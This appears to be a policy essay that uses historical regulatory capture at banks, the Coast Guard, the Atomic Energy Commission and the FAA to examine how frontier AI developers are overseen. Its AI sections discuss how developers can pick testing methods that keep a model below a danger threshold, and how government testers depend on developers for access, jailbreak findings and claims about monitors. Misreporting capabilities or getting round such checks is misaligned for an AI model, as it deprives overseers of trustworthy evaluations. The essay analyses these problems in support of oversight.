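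A limit on leverage has the same weakness, as the SEC's managers objected. Colliard (2015) concluded from a theoretical model in which banks choose their own risk models that leverage limits are counterproductive. He prefers to penalize banks that report low risk and then suffer unusually large losses. The trading rules already did this, but he thinks the penalty needs to change where the uncertainty is about rare, extreme losses. Mariathasan and Merrouche, by contrast, call a simple leverage limit a step in the right direction because it restricts how much a bank can gain by misreporting.

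Regulators kept the models but limited how far they could lower a bank's capital requirements. In Basel II's first years, the Basel Committee used temporary floors, which started at 95 percent of the Basel I requirement and fell to 80 percent. In 2017 it agreed on a permanent output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. The full floor was originally due in 2027, according to a summary by the consulting firm Management Solutions (2018), but the committee later delayed it by a year.

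A bank whose loans are all like the one in the first table, with 2.5 years to run, needs $7.4 million of capital per $100 million of loans if it estimates a PD of 1 percent. Halving the estimate would reduce this to $5.6 million. If the standard weights require $8 million, the full floor is $5.8 million, so the bank still keeps most of the reduction. The floor also raises the requirement for a bank that really lends only to very safe companies from $2.4 million to $5.8 million, which brings back part of the old distortion.

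The floor was only partly in force in 2026. In the European Union it started at 50 percent in 2025, rose to 55 percent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. In the example, a 55 percent floor would be $4.4 million, too low to affect the bank that halved its estimate. Britain planned to begin phasing in its floor in January 2027. American agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on March 19, 2026, according to a post by Simpson Thacher lawyers on Columbia Law School's blog about corporations and markets.

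### AI developers and their own thresholds

AI developers also judge their own risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Each company runs many of the tests itself and decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. A model that stays below the threshold may reach customers sooner and at lower cost, so the company can gain from a low result much as a bank gains from a low default estimate.

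A developer can also choose among several defensible methods of testing a model. Suppose the threshold is success on half of a set of difficult virology tasks. The model might solve 40 percent with one attempt at each task and 60 percent with ten. Both figures are accurate, but only the second puts the model over the threshold, and the developer decides which to use.

Developers have more freedom than the banks did. Regulators wrote the Basel formula and decided that capital should cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, so a bank controlled only some of the inputs. A developer sets the risk threshold as well as making the estimates, and it can change the threshold. Its incentives are also less consistent. A bank needs slightly less capital each time it lowers its risk estimate, whereas a developer gains most when a lower score moves its model from just above a threshold to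 just below it. Some developers may benefit from exaggerating risk, if a frightening test result makes their product look powerful or, as Yann LeCun suspects of Anthropic, helps to win rules that restrict competitors.

Unlike banks' estimates of default, a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk would be hard to check later. Behn and colleagues used counts of actual defaults to show that German banks had been too optimistic. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its models cause a catastrophe at one in 1,000 a year, and the true chance is one in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent likely if the developer is right and 90 percent likely if it is wrong. Those ten years would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right, and developers replace their models much sooner than that.

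Claims about what a model can do are easier to check. Outside testers can run the developer's tests on the same model in the same week, much as Plosser and Santos compared several banks' estimates for the same loan. After release, people can count jailbreaks and other common failures. If a model proved more capable than its developer had reported, a regulator with the necessary powers could require more outside testing of that company's next model, as bank supervisors raise a bank's capital requirement when its trading losses exceed its estimates too often. This would give developers a reason to measure capabilities honestly, but it wouldn't reveal whether they had underestimated the chance that someone would use those capabilities to cause a disaster.

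## What happens when the state relies on the company's expertise and computing?

Bank supervisors wrote the formula that turned banks' estimates into capital requirements, so they understood what they were asking banks to estimate. An agency that buys or tests a new technology may not understand it that well. It may have lost its engineers to better-paid jobs, or never had any who knew the technology, so it asks the company to explain its own product and can't easily tell whether the explanation is good. After a few years, it may also find that nobody else can do the work and that rejecting the product would be worse than living with its faults.

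Suppose the government loses $100 million if a ship fails. A sound design has a 5 percent chance of failing, for an average loss of $5 million, and a poor one has a 50 percent chance, for an average loss of $50 million. If another shipyard could supply a sound design for an extra $20 million, an agency with good engineers would replace the poor design and keep the sound one. An agency without them couldn't tell the two apart and would have to treat them alike. But if a replacement cost an extra $60 million because no other yard had the skill, even the agency with good engineers would accept the poor design.

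### A contractor in charge of the Coast Guard's fleet

In the early 2000s, American agencies handed some of their largest purchases to lead systems integrators, companies that manage a whole program for the government and make decisions that officials would normally make. In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired one, Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to manage Deepwater, a 25-year, $24 billion plan to replace or modernize its ships and aircraft.

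According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008), the Coast Guard told a joint venture in broad terms what its fleet should be able to do, such as intercepting illegal immigrants, and let the joint venture decide what to build. It chose this approach partly because it lacked the expertise to manage such a large program. Officials said they had to buy the joint venture's proposal as a package.

In *Deepwater*, Skinner (2007), inspector general of the Coast Guard's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the contract gave the joint venture full authority over technical decisions. The Coast Guard was only an expert "advisor", and the joint venture could ignore its advice even when that advice was right. The Coast Guard had drawn up 1,175 design standards for its ships with the American Bureau of Shipping, an independent standards organization. After hearing from the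 competing companies, it turned 85 percent of them into guidance. Companies could substitute their own standards, and nothing in the contract ensured that these were as strict. The joint venture then certified its own compliance.

Lockheed and Northrop were also the joint venture's main subcontractors. GAO warned in 2004 that the two companies alone decided whether to supply a ship or aircraft themselves or hold a competition for it.

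### The patrol boats that buckled

The plan included lengthening 49 old patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet to keep them in service until new ones arrived. Bollinger Shipyards, which had built the boats, was the subcontractor. In 2000 the Coast Guard asked Bollinger whether the longer hulls would be strong enough.

The fullest account of what happened next comes from the government's later lawsuit against Bollinger. In *United States of America v. Bollinger Shipyards, Incorporated*, Davis (2014) summarized the allegations for an appeals court, which ruled only that the case could go ahead. The dispute was about the section modulus, a measure of how well a hull resists bending along its length.

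| | Section modulus (cubic inches) |
|---|---|
| Minimum under the American Bureau of Shipping's standards | 3,113 |
| Bollinger's first figure, based on thicker hull plates than the boats had | 7,152 |
| Bollinger's three recalculations in August 2002 | 2,836, 3,037 and 5,232 |
| Figure Bollinger then gave the Coast Guard | 5,232 |
| True figure, calculated after the first boat failed | 2,615 |

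One number in the highest recalculation was 16,000 times too large. Bollinger used 3,037 in an internal draft but reported 5,232. When Coast Guard officials questioned the change from 7,152, Bollinger said the American Bureau of Shipping would review the calculation, but never asked for a review. Bollinger's chief executive had written in an email that adverse results could make the conversion "an un-economical solution".

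The first boat, the Matagorda, was delivered in March 2004 and buckled within six months. By the time the Coast Guard realized the figure was wrong, it had accepted four boats. It accepted four more after attempts to strengthen them, but those boats failed too, and in November 2006 it stopped using all eight. The program had cost close to $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coast Guard Deepwater Acquisition Programs* (2010). Bollinger eventually agreed to pay $8.5 million and drop its own contract claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Bollinger Shipyards Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Suit*.

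The Coast Guard was already suspicious of the false figure and could have insisted on seeing the independent review before it accepted a boat. It also missed problems that took no engineering skill to find. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) examined the boats' wiring and electronics, not their hulls. The contractor had wrongly certified that its cables met a rule on toxic smoke and that its outdoor equipment could withstand the weather. On one form it wrote that there were no weather requirements and that certification was "not really beneficial", although it cited the standard containing those requirements on the same form. The inspector general concluded that the Coast Guard would have noticed if it had reviewed the paperwork.

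The Coast Guard's engineers did spot a danger in a larger ship, the National Security Cutter. They warned during the design phase that the hull might not last as long as it should, but officials told GAO that the engineers had no authority to change it and that their advice was ignored. The Coast Guard had authorized two of the eight ships before it decided to modify the design.

Some of the dependence was also unnecessary. When the Coast Guard needed new helicopter engines, the inspector general advised it to manage the work itself, which he expected to be faster and cheaper. The Coast Guard refused because it thought the joint venture reduced its risks. Yet by June 2007 its own repair center had fitted 72 of the 84 sets of engines delivered, while the joint venture and Lockheed had received an estimated $46 million or more in administrative expenses and fees, according to Skinner.

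Parts of this story look like capture. Officials relaxed the standards after hearing from the companies, and the public paid for boats it couldn't use. Four of the seven top Coast Guard officers who retired between 1998 and early 2007 took jobs with companies involved in Deepwater, according to a Washington Post article quoted by the Congressional Research Service, though the reporters found no sign of anything illegal. But an agency short of skilled buyers had an honest reason to hire an outside manager, and nobody has shown that the hope of a job influenced the contract.

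### What the Coast Guard took back

In April 2007 Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, announced that the service would run Deepwater itself. Coast Guard staff replaced company staff as leaders of the project teams, and Coast Guard engineers gained the authority to approve technical standards. The Coast Guard gave the American Bureau of Shipping a larger part in certifying ships. It also took the next class of patrol boats away from the joint venture and held an open competition for the contract, which Bollinger won in 2008.

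The Coast Guard had based its $24.2 billion budget on what the joint venture expected its contracts to cost. When the Coast Guard later made its own estimates for some of the ships and aircraft, the expected cost of those items rose by as much as $2.7 billion, or about 39 percent, according to GAO testimony quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

The Coast Guard took longer to recover its expertise than its authority. In 2008 almost 20 percent of its acquisition jobs were vacant, and contractors held every cost analyst job in its aviation program. Its military officers also moved to new posts every three years. Rotation is a standard remedy for capture, but GAO found that it limited how much the officers learned about managing purchases.

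### Future Combat Systems and the limits Congress set

The Army hired Boeing in 2003 to manage Future Combat Systems, a plan to develop 14 major weapon systems and the network connecting them, with an estimated 63 million lines of software. Like the Coast Guard, the Army thought its own staff couldn't manage the work. But GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) describes the Army and Boeing making decisions together, a closer relationship than in Deepwater. Boeing could have earned more than 80 percent of its fee by a design review planned for 2011, although most cost increases in weapons programs come after that stage. The secretary of defense's office could have checked the program independently, but it let the Army use its own cost estimates instead of the office's much higher ones. David Walker, who then ran GAO, warned that a government in such a partnership can become "increasingly invested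 in the results of shared decisions", according to Government Executive's *Big Contracts, Big Problems* (2007). An official who helped choose a design has a reason to defend it even if he wants nothing from the company. The Pentagon replied that the relationship was typical of large purchases. It canceled the program in 2009.

Congress first addressed the conflict of interest. A law passed in 2006 barred companies that manage a major Pentagon program, known as lead systems integrators, from having a direct financial interest in building its parts, with some exceptions. Another, signed in January 2008, banned the Pentagon from awarding new lead systems integrator contracts for major systems, starting in October 2010. Congress imposed a similar ban on the Coast Guard in 2010, again with exceptions. These laws returned decisions to officials, but the agencies still had to find people qualified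 to make them.

### What AI testers can do without permission

CAISI starts with more expertise than the Coast Guard had in 2002. Transformer reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its main weakness is that it doesn't control the models it tests, and UK AISI has the same problem.

| Model | What either institute can do alone | What needs the developer's consent |
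|---|---|---|
| Open model that anyone can download | Run it on its own computers and remove the safeguards | See records of how the developer trained it |
| Closed model already on sale | Use it, and look for jailbreaks, as a customer could | Test it with safeguards switched off, or see internal records |
| Closed model before release | Almost nothing | Any test at all, and the time to carry it out |

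If the developer leaves the safeguards on, testers may learn only that the model refuses to help with a biological weapon. They would then depend on the developer's word about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

The developer also decides how long testers have, because it chooses when to hand over the model and when to release it. Suppose testers have a 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day. They would then have a 23 percent chance of finding it in five days and a 64 percent chance in 20. A report that testers found nothing serious therefore means little unless readers know how long the testers looked.

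Even with good access, testers may need the developer to explain what they find. If they get past one safeguard, the developer may reply that a separate monitoring system would have caught the attack. Unless they can test that system too, they are in much the same position as the Coast Guard officials who asked about the hull. Like the Coast Guard under the Deepwater contract, CAISI can only advise.

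Governments have more alternatives than the Coast Guard had after it bought a whole fleet as a package. Several companies build frontier models, so an agency can replace one supplier with another, as the Pentagon has tried to do with Anthropic. A developer that refused to let anyone test its models would also stand out if its competitors agreed to testing. Competition offers less protection when one company's model is far ahead, or when all the developers refuse the same kind of test.

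### The Energy Department's computers

More government computing would help testers run larger experiments on open models, but it wouldn't give them access to closed ones. For that, a developer would have to put its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a machine the government controls. Testers could then run as many tests as they liked without the developer watching, and it would be harder for the developer to cut off their access.

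The Energy Department has some experience with such arrangements. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide a model for scientific research on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to support its Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, and that Energy's attractions include its supercomputing agreement with AI companies and its national security resources.

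These agreements are for research, and permission to use a model for physics doesn't necessarily include permission to attack it. The agreements could also increase the state's dependence. If a laboratory builds its work around one company's model, officials may hesitate to restrict that model because their own scientists would lose it. An agreement would be more useful for oversight if it let testers use the same copy of the model and keep it for a fixed period, whatever they found.

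### The weaknesses UK AISI found

The British institute's record is the best evidence that testers can depend on developers for access and still report unwelcome findings. According to Transformer, the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several of the institute's findings but none of CAISI's. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. An institute that had become too friendly to developers would be unlikely to keep looking for such flaws or to publish that result.

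CAISI, the American center, may have reported flaws privately or in classified work, and the White House has stopped it from publishing its assessments, so the contrast between the two institutes doesn't show that CAISI found nothing. Both institutes rely on voluntary access, so dependence on developers can't by itself explain why their public records differ.

UK AISI's success probably owes much to its larger staff and budget. It also has close ties to Britain's security agencies. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. People with that background can recognize a serious cyber weakness without asking the developer.

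The institute can also prove that a jailbreak works by repeating it, which makes the finding hard for the developer to dismiss. Developers have reasons to want this help, since a flaw that testers report before release is less damaging than one that criminals find afterward. They can accept such findings, fix what they can and still release the model.

Developers might be less welcoming if the institute concluded that a model was too dangerous to release at all. Developers also write the safety documents, so readers cannot learn from them which findings were left out. A harder test of the institute's independence would be whether it still received a developer's next model on the same terms after publishing a conclusion that the developer disputed.

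## Can one agency promote and police an industry? Reactor safety at the Atomic Energy Commission

Skilled testers with full access to a product could still fail the public if their government wants the product to succeed. From 1954 until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Memos and sworn testimony show how the AEC responded when its own experts doubted that reactors were safe.

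### A law with two goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to encourage the peaceful use of nuclear power and to write rules to protect the public from radiation. The agency also built and tested nuclear weapons. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) covers the agency's regulators through the 1960s. Walker worked as a historian for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulation, but he wrote that the NRC gave him every relevant document and complete independence.

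Congress oversaw the AEC through a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had 18 members, nine each from the House and the Senate, and by the early 1960s it authorized the agency's whole budget. Its members wanted reactors to be safe, but they also wanted many more of them and often complained that licensing took too long. In 1956 Chet Holifield, later one of the committee's chairmen, co-sponsored a bill to make the AEC build six reactors itself, which the House narrowly defeated. If the committee disagreed with the AEC, the agency had no other committee to turn to, and neither did anyone who thought the AEC and the committee were both moving too fast.

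An agency that promotes an industry has a reason to be careful, because one disaster could finish the industry. But the disaster may never come, while delays cost money immediately. Suppose a new safety system would cost $100 million and save the public an average of $150 million by making accidents less likely. An agency that weighed only those figures would require the system, but one that must also help the industry grow might add $100 million in lost reactor orders to the cost and decide against it. Its officials could reach that decision in good faith, since the law required them to consider both goals.

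### Why large reactors needed emergency cooling

A reactor splits uranium atoms in its core, and water carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the splitting stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. At first this decay heat is about 7 percent of the reactor's normal output, which is enough to melt the core. An emergency core cooling system has to spray or flood the core with new water within about a minute.

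Engineers had expected the containment, a strong building around the reactor, to hold the radioactivity even if a core melted. Then utilities began ordering much larger reactors. WASH-740, a government accident study from 1957, assumed a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, with decay heat starting at 35 megawatts. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, and its decay heat starts at about 210 megawatts.

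Containment buildings had not grown in proportion to the reactors. By 1966 the AEC's experts accepted that a molten core might burn through the building's floor and into the ground, an accident they nicknamed the "China syndrome". From then on, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at a realistic scale.

### The accident study of 1964–65

In 1964 the AEC asked scientists at its Brookhaven laboratory to update WASH-740. Congress would soon decide whether to renew the Price-Anderson Act, which limited compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million and committed the government to pay most of it.

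The Brookhaven scientists estimated that the worst accident could do $17 billion of damage, about 30 times that limit, and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. One early estimate put the deaths at 45,000. From 1,500 reactor-years without such an accident, a consulting firm could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have a catastrophe every five years on average. The firm believed the true risk was much lower, and some experts guessed one in a billion, but there was too little operating experience to confirm it.

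These results put the AEC in an awkward position. Opponents of nuclear power would quote the damage estimates if the agency published them, but Congress might see no need for Price-Anderson if the agency said that serious accidents were practically impossible. The AEC's reactor development division objected to the study's assumptions almost from the start. In January 1965 Clifford Beck, the official in charge of the update, showed drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. The committee urged him to keep the results from the public.

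Commissioner John Palfrey at first wanted to publish the study. He told his colleagues that the agency seemed to be calling the risk small enough for the public to bear but too large for the manufacturers. The commissioners decided instead to send the Joint Committee a two-page letter saying that damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, without giving figures. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, showed Holifield a draft before the letter was sent. Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to report on the study, and Palfrey later told an activist, David Pesonen, that no new report existed.

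In *The Nation* in October 1965, Pesonen accused the agency of suppressing the study. The AEC kept denying it and did not release the working papers until 1973, long after Congress had renewed Price-Anderson.

Of all the AEC's disputes over safety, this one looks most like capture. The industry asked the agency to hide the results, and it did, so the public had to judge nuclear power without them. But the AEC's own promoters had objected before the industry saw the drafts, so the agency might have hidden the results even without the industry's request. Walker thinks the update contained no vital new insights for engineers, but he still concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its regulation.

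### A warning letter held back

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed reactor applications for the AEC. In 1966 it drafted a letter urging the agency to improve emergency cooling and to look for designs that could survive a melted core if the cooling failed. The commissioners asked the panel not to send it. They feared the public would misunderstand the letter, especially as opposition was growing to a second reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City.

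They offered to set up a task force instead, and the panel reluctantly agreed. Half of the task force's 12 members came from industry. In October 1967 the task force reported that existing emergency cooling was reliable, but admitted that nobody knew enough to be certain that a containment would survive a meltdown. The AEC published the report but left this admission out of its press release. It also removed the report's serial number, which made a copy harder to find.

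### The Idaho tests and the national hearings

Between November 1970 and March 1971, engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with an electrically heated nine-inch core. Steam pressure kept the cooling water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it escaped through the broken pipe. The model was too crude to show that a real reactor's cooling would fail. But the AEC's computer programs had not predicted the result, and the agency was relying on such programs to judge real reactors. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, engineers afterward reduced their estimates of the safety margin.

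In June 1971 the AEC adopted interim criteria for emergency cooling that every reactor in operation or awaiting a license could already meet. It also stopped paying for experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, where fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the new criteria's limit.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group based at MIT, heard about the Idaho tests from activists in Chicago and held a press conference in July. Opponents of individual reactors soon raised the issue at licensing hearings, so the AEC opened national hearings in January 1972 to settle it in a single proceeding. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter from about 1974, sides with the group but quotes the transcripts at length.

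The AEC appointed the hearing board and refused to let the challengers subpoena documents or witnesses. It released most of the staff memos they wanted only when their lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Cherry received other papers in unmarked envelopes.

| AEC expert | Doubt | What officials did | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, regulatory staff | Computer programs could not predict cooling well enough to justify a license | Adopted the interim criteria anyway | The AEC released their memo after Cherry's threat, and both men testified |
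| William Cottrell, head of nuclear safety at Oak Ridge | The criteria might not ensure effective cooling | A superior asked AEC headquarters to return Cottrell's letter, calling it a draft | The challengers put the letter in the record, and Cottrell's testimony showed that it was not a draft |
| P. L. Rittenhouse, metallurgist at Oak Ridge | Fuel rods could fail below the permitted temperature | Ended his experiments | He testified and named 28 colleagues who shared his concerns |
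| J. Curtis Haire, safety manager in Idaho | The failed tests might matter for real reactors | Made his laboratory cut nearly all discussion of this from its reports | He admitted it under questioning |

In January 1972 the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his position after he testified. The agency denied punishing Haire, and Rosen said he had to consider his move a promotion, so the motives remain uncertain. But other employees could easily have taken these changes as a warning. An AEC lawyer mistakenly gave the challengers a list of tips for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

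Stephen Hanauer, who led the task force behind the interim criteria, defended them as cautious enough. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, disagreed about a crucial assumption in the calculations. When Cherry asked Hanauer which of them understood the matter better, Hanauer said that Lauben did.

### Control over the research

Many of these disputes involved Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division and also controlled its safety research. When Cherry asked Shaw whether his office censored the Idaho reports, Shaw answered "yes", in the sense he thought Cherry meant. He said reports should contain facts and avoid speculation. Haire believed that Shaw's staff wanted to avoid spending time on the public's questions about nuclear safety.

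Shaw cared most about the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The reporter Robert Gillette found that from 1965 through 1968, 8.5 percent of the money Congress had approved for safety research ($12 million) went to other purposes or remained unspent. Breeder safety took a large part of the rest. In 1964 the AEC had planned to finish a small test reactor in Idaho by mid-1966 and use it for a realistic trial of emergency cooling. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* reports that Shaw blamed the contractor for delays he had authorized himself. Meanwhile, the AEC kept licensing large reactors. In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still under way, it told local boards to ignore the cooling dispute and proceed with 17 new plants.

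None of this required industry influence, because Shaw's division existed to develop new reactors and safety tests competed with the breeder reactor for money. By controlling the budget, he could also prevent tests that might have produced inconvenient evidence, which is harder for outsiders to discover than a suppressed report.

To protect staff who had angered Shaw, Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, transferred them to work outside Shaw's control. He wrote to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. Not all of the AEC's leaders wanted staff to stay silent. Schlesinger had asked Weinberg to make sure that Oak Ridge staff testified "fully and without reservation".

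Weinberg lost his job at the end of 1973. In a memoir two decades later, he recalled Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. This suggests that his views on safety counted against him, but we have only his account of the conversation. His support for a different reactor design from Shaw's breeder may also have contributed.

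### Two memos about containment

Another dispute became public only years later. Many reactors had a small containment that relied on a pool of water or on ice to condense escaping steam and keep the pressure down. If steam bypassed the water or ice, it could overload the containment. Hanauer (1972), in the September memo *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, recommended that the AEC discourage such designs and stop accepting them for new reactors after a certain date. That same year, he defended the agency's cooling criteria in public.

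His colleague Hendrie (1972) replied five days later that a ban was attractive in some ways, because a larger, dry containment was simpler and avoided the bypass problem. But he added that the industry and the regulators had fully accepted the smaller type, and that reversing this policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". It would raise questions about reactors already running and might prevent General Electric and Westinghouse from getting licenses for others.

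The AEC did not adopt the ban. Joseph Hendrie later became chairman of the NRC. Congress knew about the memos by 1978, and a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on them that September but canceled it, according to a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980). Senators questioned Hendrie about the memos in 1980.

The memos made news again in 2011 after the disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where the reactors had this kind of containment. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 23 American reactors with the same model, the Mark I. The disaster doesn't prove that Hanauer's specific fear was right, because a tsunami had cut off the power needed for cooling, and another type of containment might also have failed. Hendrie's reply shows why regulators find it hard to question a design after they have approved many copies of it, and he could have reasoned this way without any pressure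 from a manufacturer.

### The case for the AEC's regulators

Walker also describes regulators who made real demands of the industry. In 1965 the advisory panel warned that the steel vessel around a reactor's core might burst. Manufacturers called the problem academic, and one said the chance of a massive failure was zero. The AEC staff still wrote detailed guidelines for building and inspecting the vessels, and the engineers' professional society later adopted many of them. The staff and the panel also made companies improve the emergency cooling in new reactors and in some already under construction. A General Electric representative complained that his company was having to design safety systems instead of power plants.

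The hearings also brought some change. In 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw and soon obtained his resignation. That December the AEC tightened its criteria and lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Most manufacturers had asked for weaker rules. Henry Kendall, the physicist who led the challengers' technical work, called the staff's proposed changes largely "cosmetic" because the basic experiments were still missing.

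The Idaho test reactor ran its first large-break tests with a nuclear core in the late 1970s. The fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted, and in 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations. These results supported the AEC's confidence in emergency cooling, but Rosen and Colmar were still right that nobody in 1971 knew enough to license the reactors. The AEC had taken a risk and presented it to the public as settled engineering.

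This makes the record hard to classify. If it was capture, it was probably weak capture, since the vessel guidelines and better cooling suggest that the public was better off with the AEC than without it. But the agency's own commitments explain Shaw's research budget and Hendrie's memo at least as well as the industry's influence does.

### Did the 1974 split solve the problem?

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved nuclear development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC soon showed that it could make costly demands. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down after finding a mistake in the calculations of whether their pipes could survive an earthquake.

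Two weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water leaked out. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the leak confused the operators and they turned the cooling down. About half of the core melted, though the containment held most of the radioactivity. The accident began with a small leak, while experts had argued for years about the sudden break of a large pipe.

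President Carter appointed a commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It reported that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes favored the industry's convenience over safety. It also found the agency too absorbed in licensing new plants and too focused on large pipe breaks. A valve like the one that stuck at Three Mile Island had stuck at an Ohio reactor in 1977, and the operators there had also turned down the emergency cooling, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC made sure that other operators learned from it.

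The split therefore removed the legal duty to promote nuclear power, but it didn't change what officials had learned to look for. Many AEC regulators had moved to the NRC, and Hendrie became its chairman in 1977. Still, the Kemeny commission never suggested recombining the two jobs, and no NRC official could take money from safety research to build a breeder. After the accident, the NRC became much more demanding and the industry created its own safety body.

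Critics later blamed the NRC for making reactors too slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the agency to include in its mission statement a commitment to regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The new statement, approved in early 2025, refers to "enabling" safe nuclear power. The new mandate is milder than the 1954 one, since an agency can avoid needless delay without wanting more reactors. But somebody has to decide which delays are needless, and the staff may hesitate to request another test if they expect critics to call it unnecessary.

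In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. Another order told the Energy Department to approve some test reactors itself, with the goal of having three running by July 4, 2026. For those reactors, the department that promotes nuclear power also decides whether they are safe, much as the AEC did. The 1974 law that separated these two roles is still in force, but a president can have new projects approved without that separation.

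### Clayton's comparison with aviation

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has a more favorable view of dual mandates. He told CNBC on September 30, 2026, that when aviation came to America, "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," according to Asianet Newsable. He promised to do the same with AI.

For decades from 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote flying as well as to make it safe, and flying became much safer over that time.

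In May 1996 a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing discount airline, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, an internal FAA review had suggested that the agency consider making the airline requalify for its certificate, but the FAA put ValuJet under closer inspection instead. Congress responded to the crash that year by removing the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties and making safety its highest priority, a change Clayton did not mention.

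The change may be only weak evidence against his argument. The lawmakers who wrote the final version said they were addressing a public perception of conflict and did not expect the FAA to reorganize. The new law still required the agency to encourage civil aviation, and the FAA continued to let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's planes. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Removing the duty to promote an industry does little good if the overseer still relies on the company's judgment, as the Coast Guard did with its patrol boats.

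Aviation had other protections that probably mattered more than the wording of the FAA's mandate. Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes. It has no duty to promote airlines, does not write their rules, and can publicly criticize the FAA's mistakes. Crashes also leave wreckage and recordings, and for decades they happened often enough for investigators to learn which precautions worked. The AEC had no independent investigator, and major reactor accidents were so rare that nobody could check its estimates against experience.

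Frontier AI is closer to the AEC's situation. CAISI has to help the industry as well as test its models, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. When the White House told the center to stop publishing its assessments, outsiders lost a way to see whether these duties were affecting its work. The order may have had a good security reason, but the AEC also believed it had good reasons in 1965.

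To follow aviation's example, Clayton could ask Congress for an AI version of the safety board, with the power to demand records after a serious incident and publish its findings. If the incident reports his task force is considering went only to an agency that also promotes the industry, its officials would again have to decide whether to publish evidence that could slow the industry.

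## Does the language of a race weaken oversight?

Officials at an agency that promotes an industry dislike delay because it reduces sales. If they also believe that their country is racing a foreign rival, they may think delay endangers national security. They could then side with a company against a safety check without wanting anything from the company, because they would share its goal. An official who asked for another test might seem to be helping the rival.

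Suppose a four-week test of a new AI model would prevent an average of $300 million in harm and cost $50 million in lost sales. Without a rival, the test is worthwhile. But suppose officials also think that coming second would cost the country $100 billion. If the four-week delay raises the chance of that by 1 percentage point, it costs another $1 billion on average, and they should skip the test. The test is still worthwhile if the delay raises the chance by only 0.1 points, which adds $100 million to the average cost.

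The decision depends on a small number that nobody can measure well. Officials may ask the company to estimate it, since the company knows how advanced its own models are and watches its competitors closely. But the company gains if they accept a higher figure, so relying on its forecast could lead to information capture.

The rival may still be real, and a government may sometimes be right to skip a slow test. Sensible officials would get their estimate of the rival's strength from someone who doesn't profit from a high one, and would say what evidence would change their minds. They would also ask how long each check takes. A developer can report a break-in without postponing a release, so a race is a poor reason to drop the duty to report it. Some checks also help in a race, such as by finding a weakness that foreign spies could use to steal a model.

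### Forecasts of Soviet missiles

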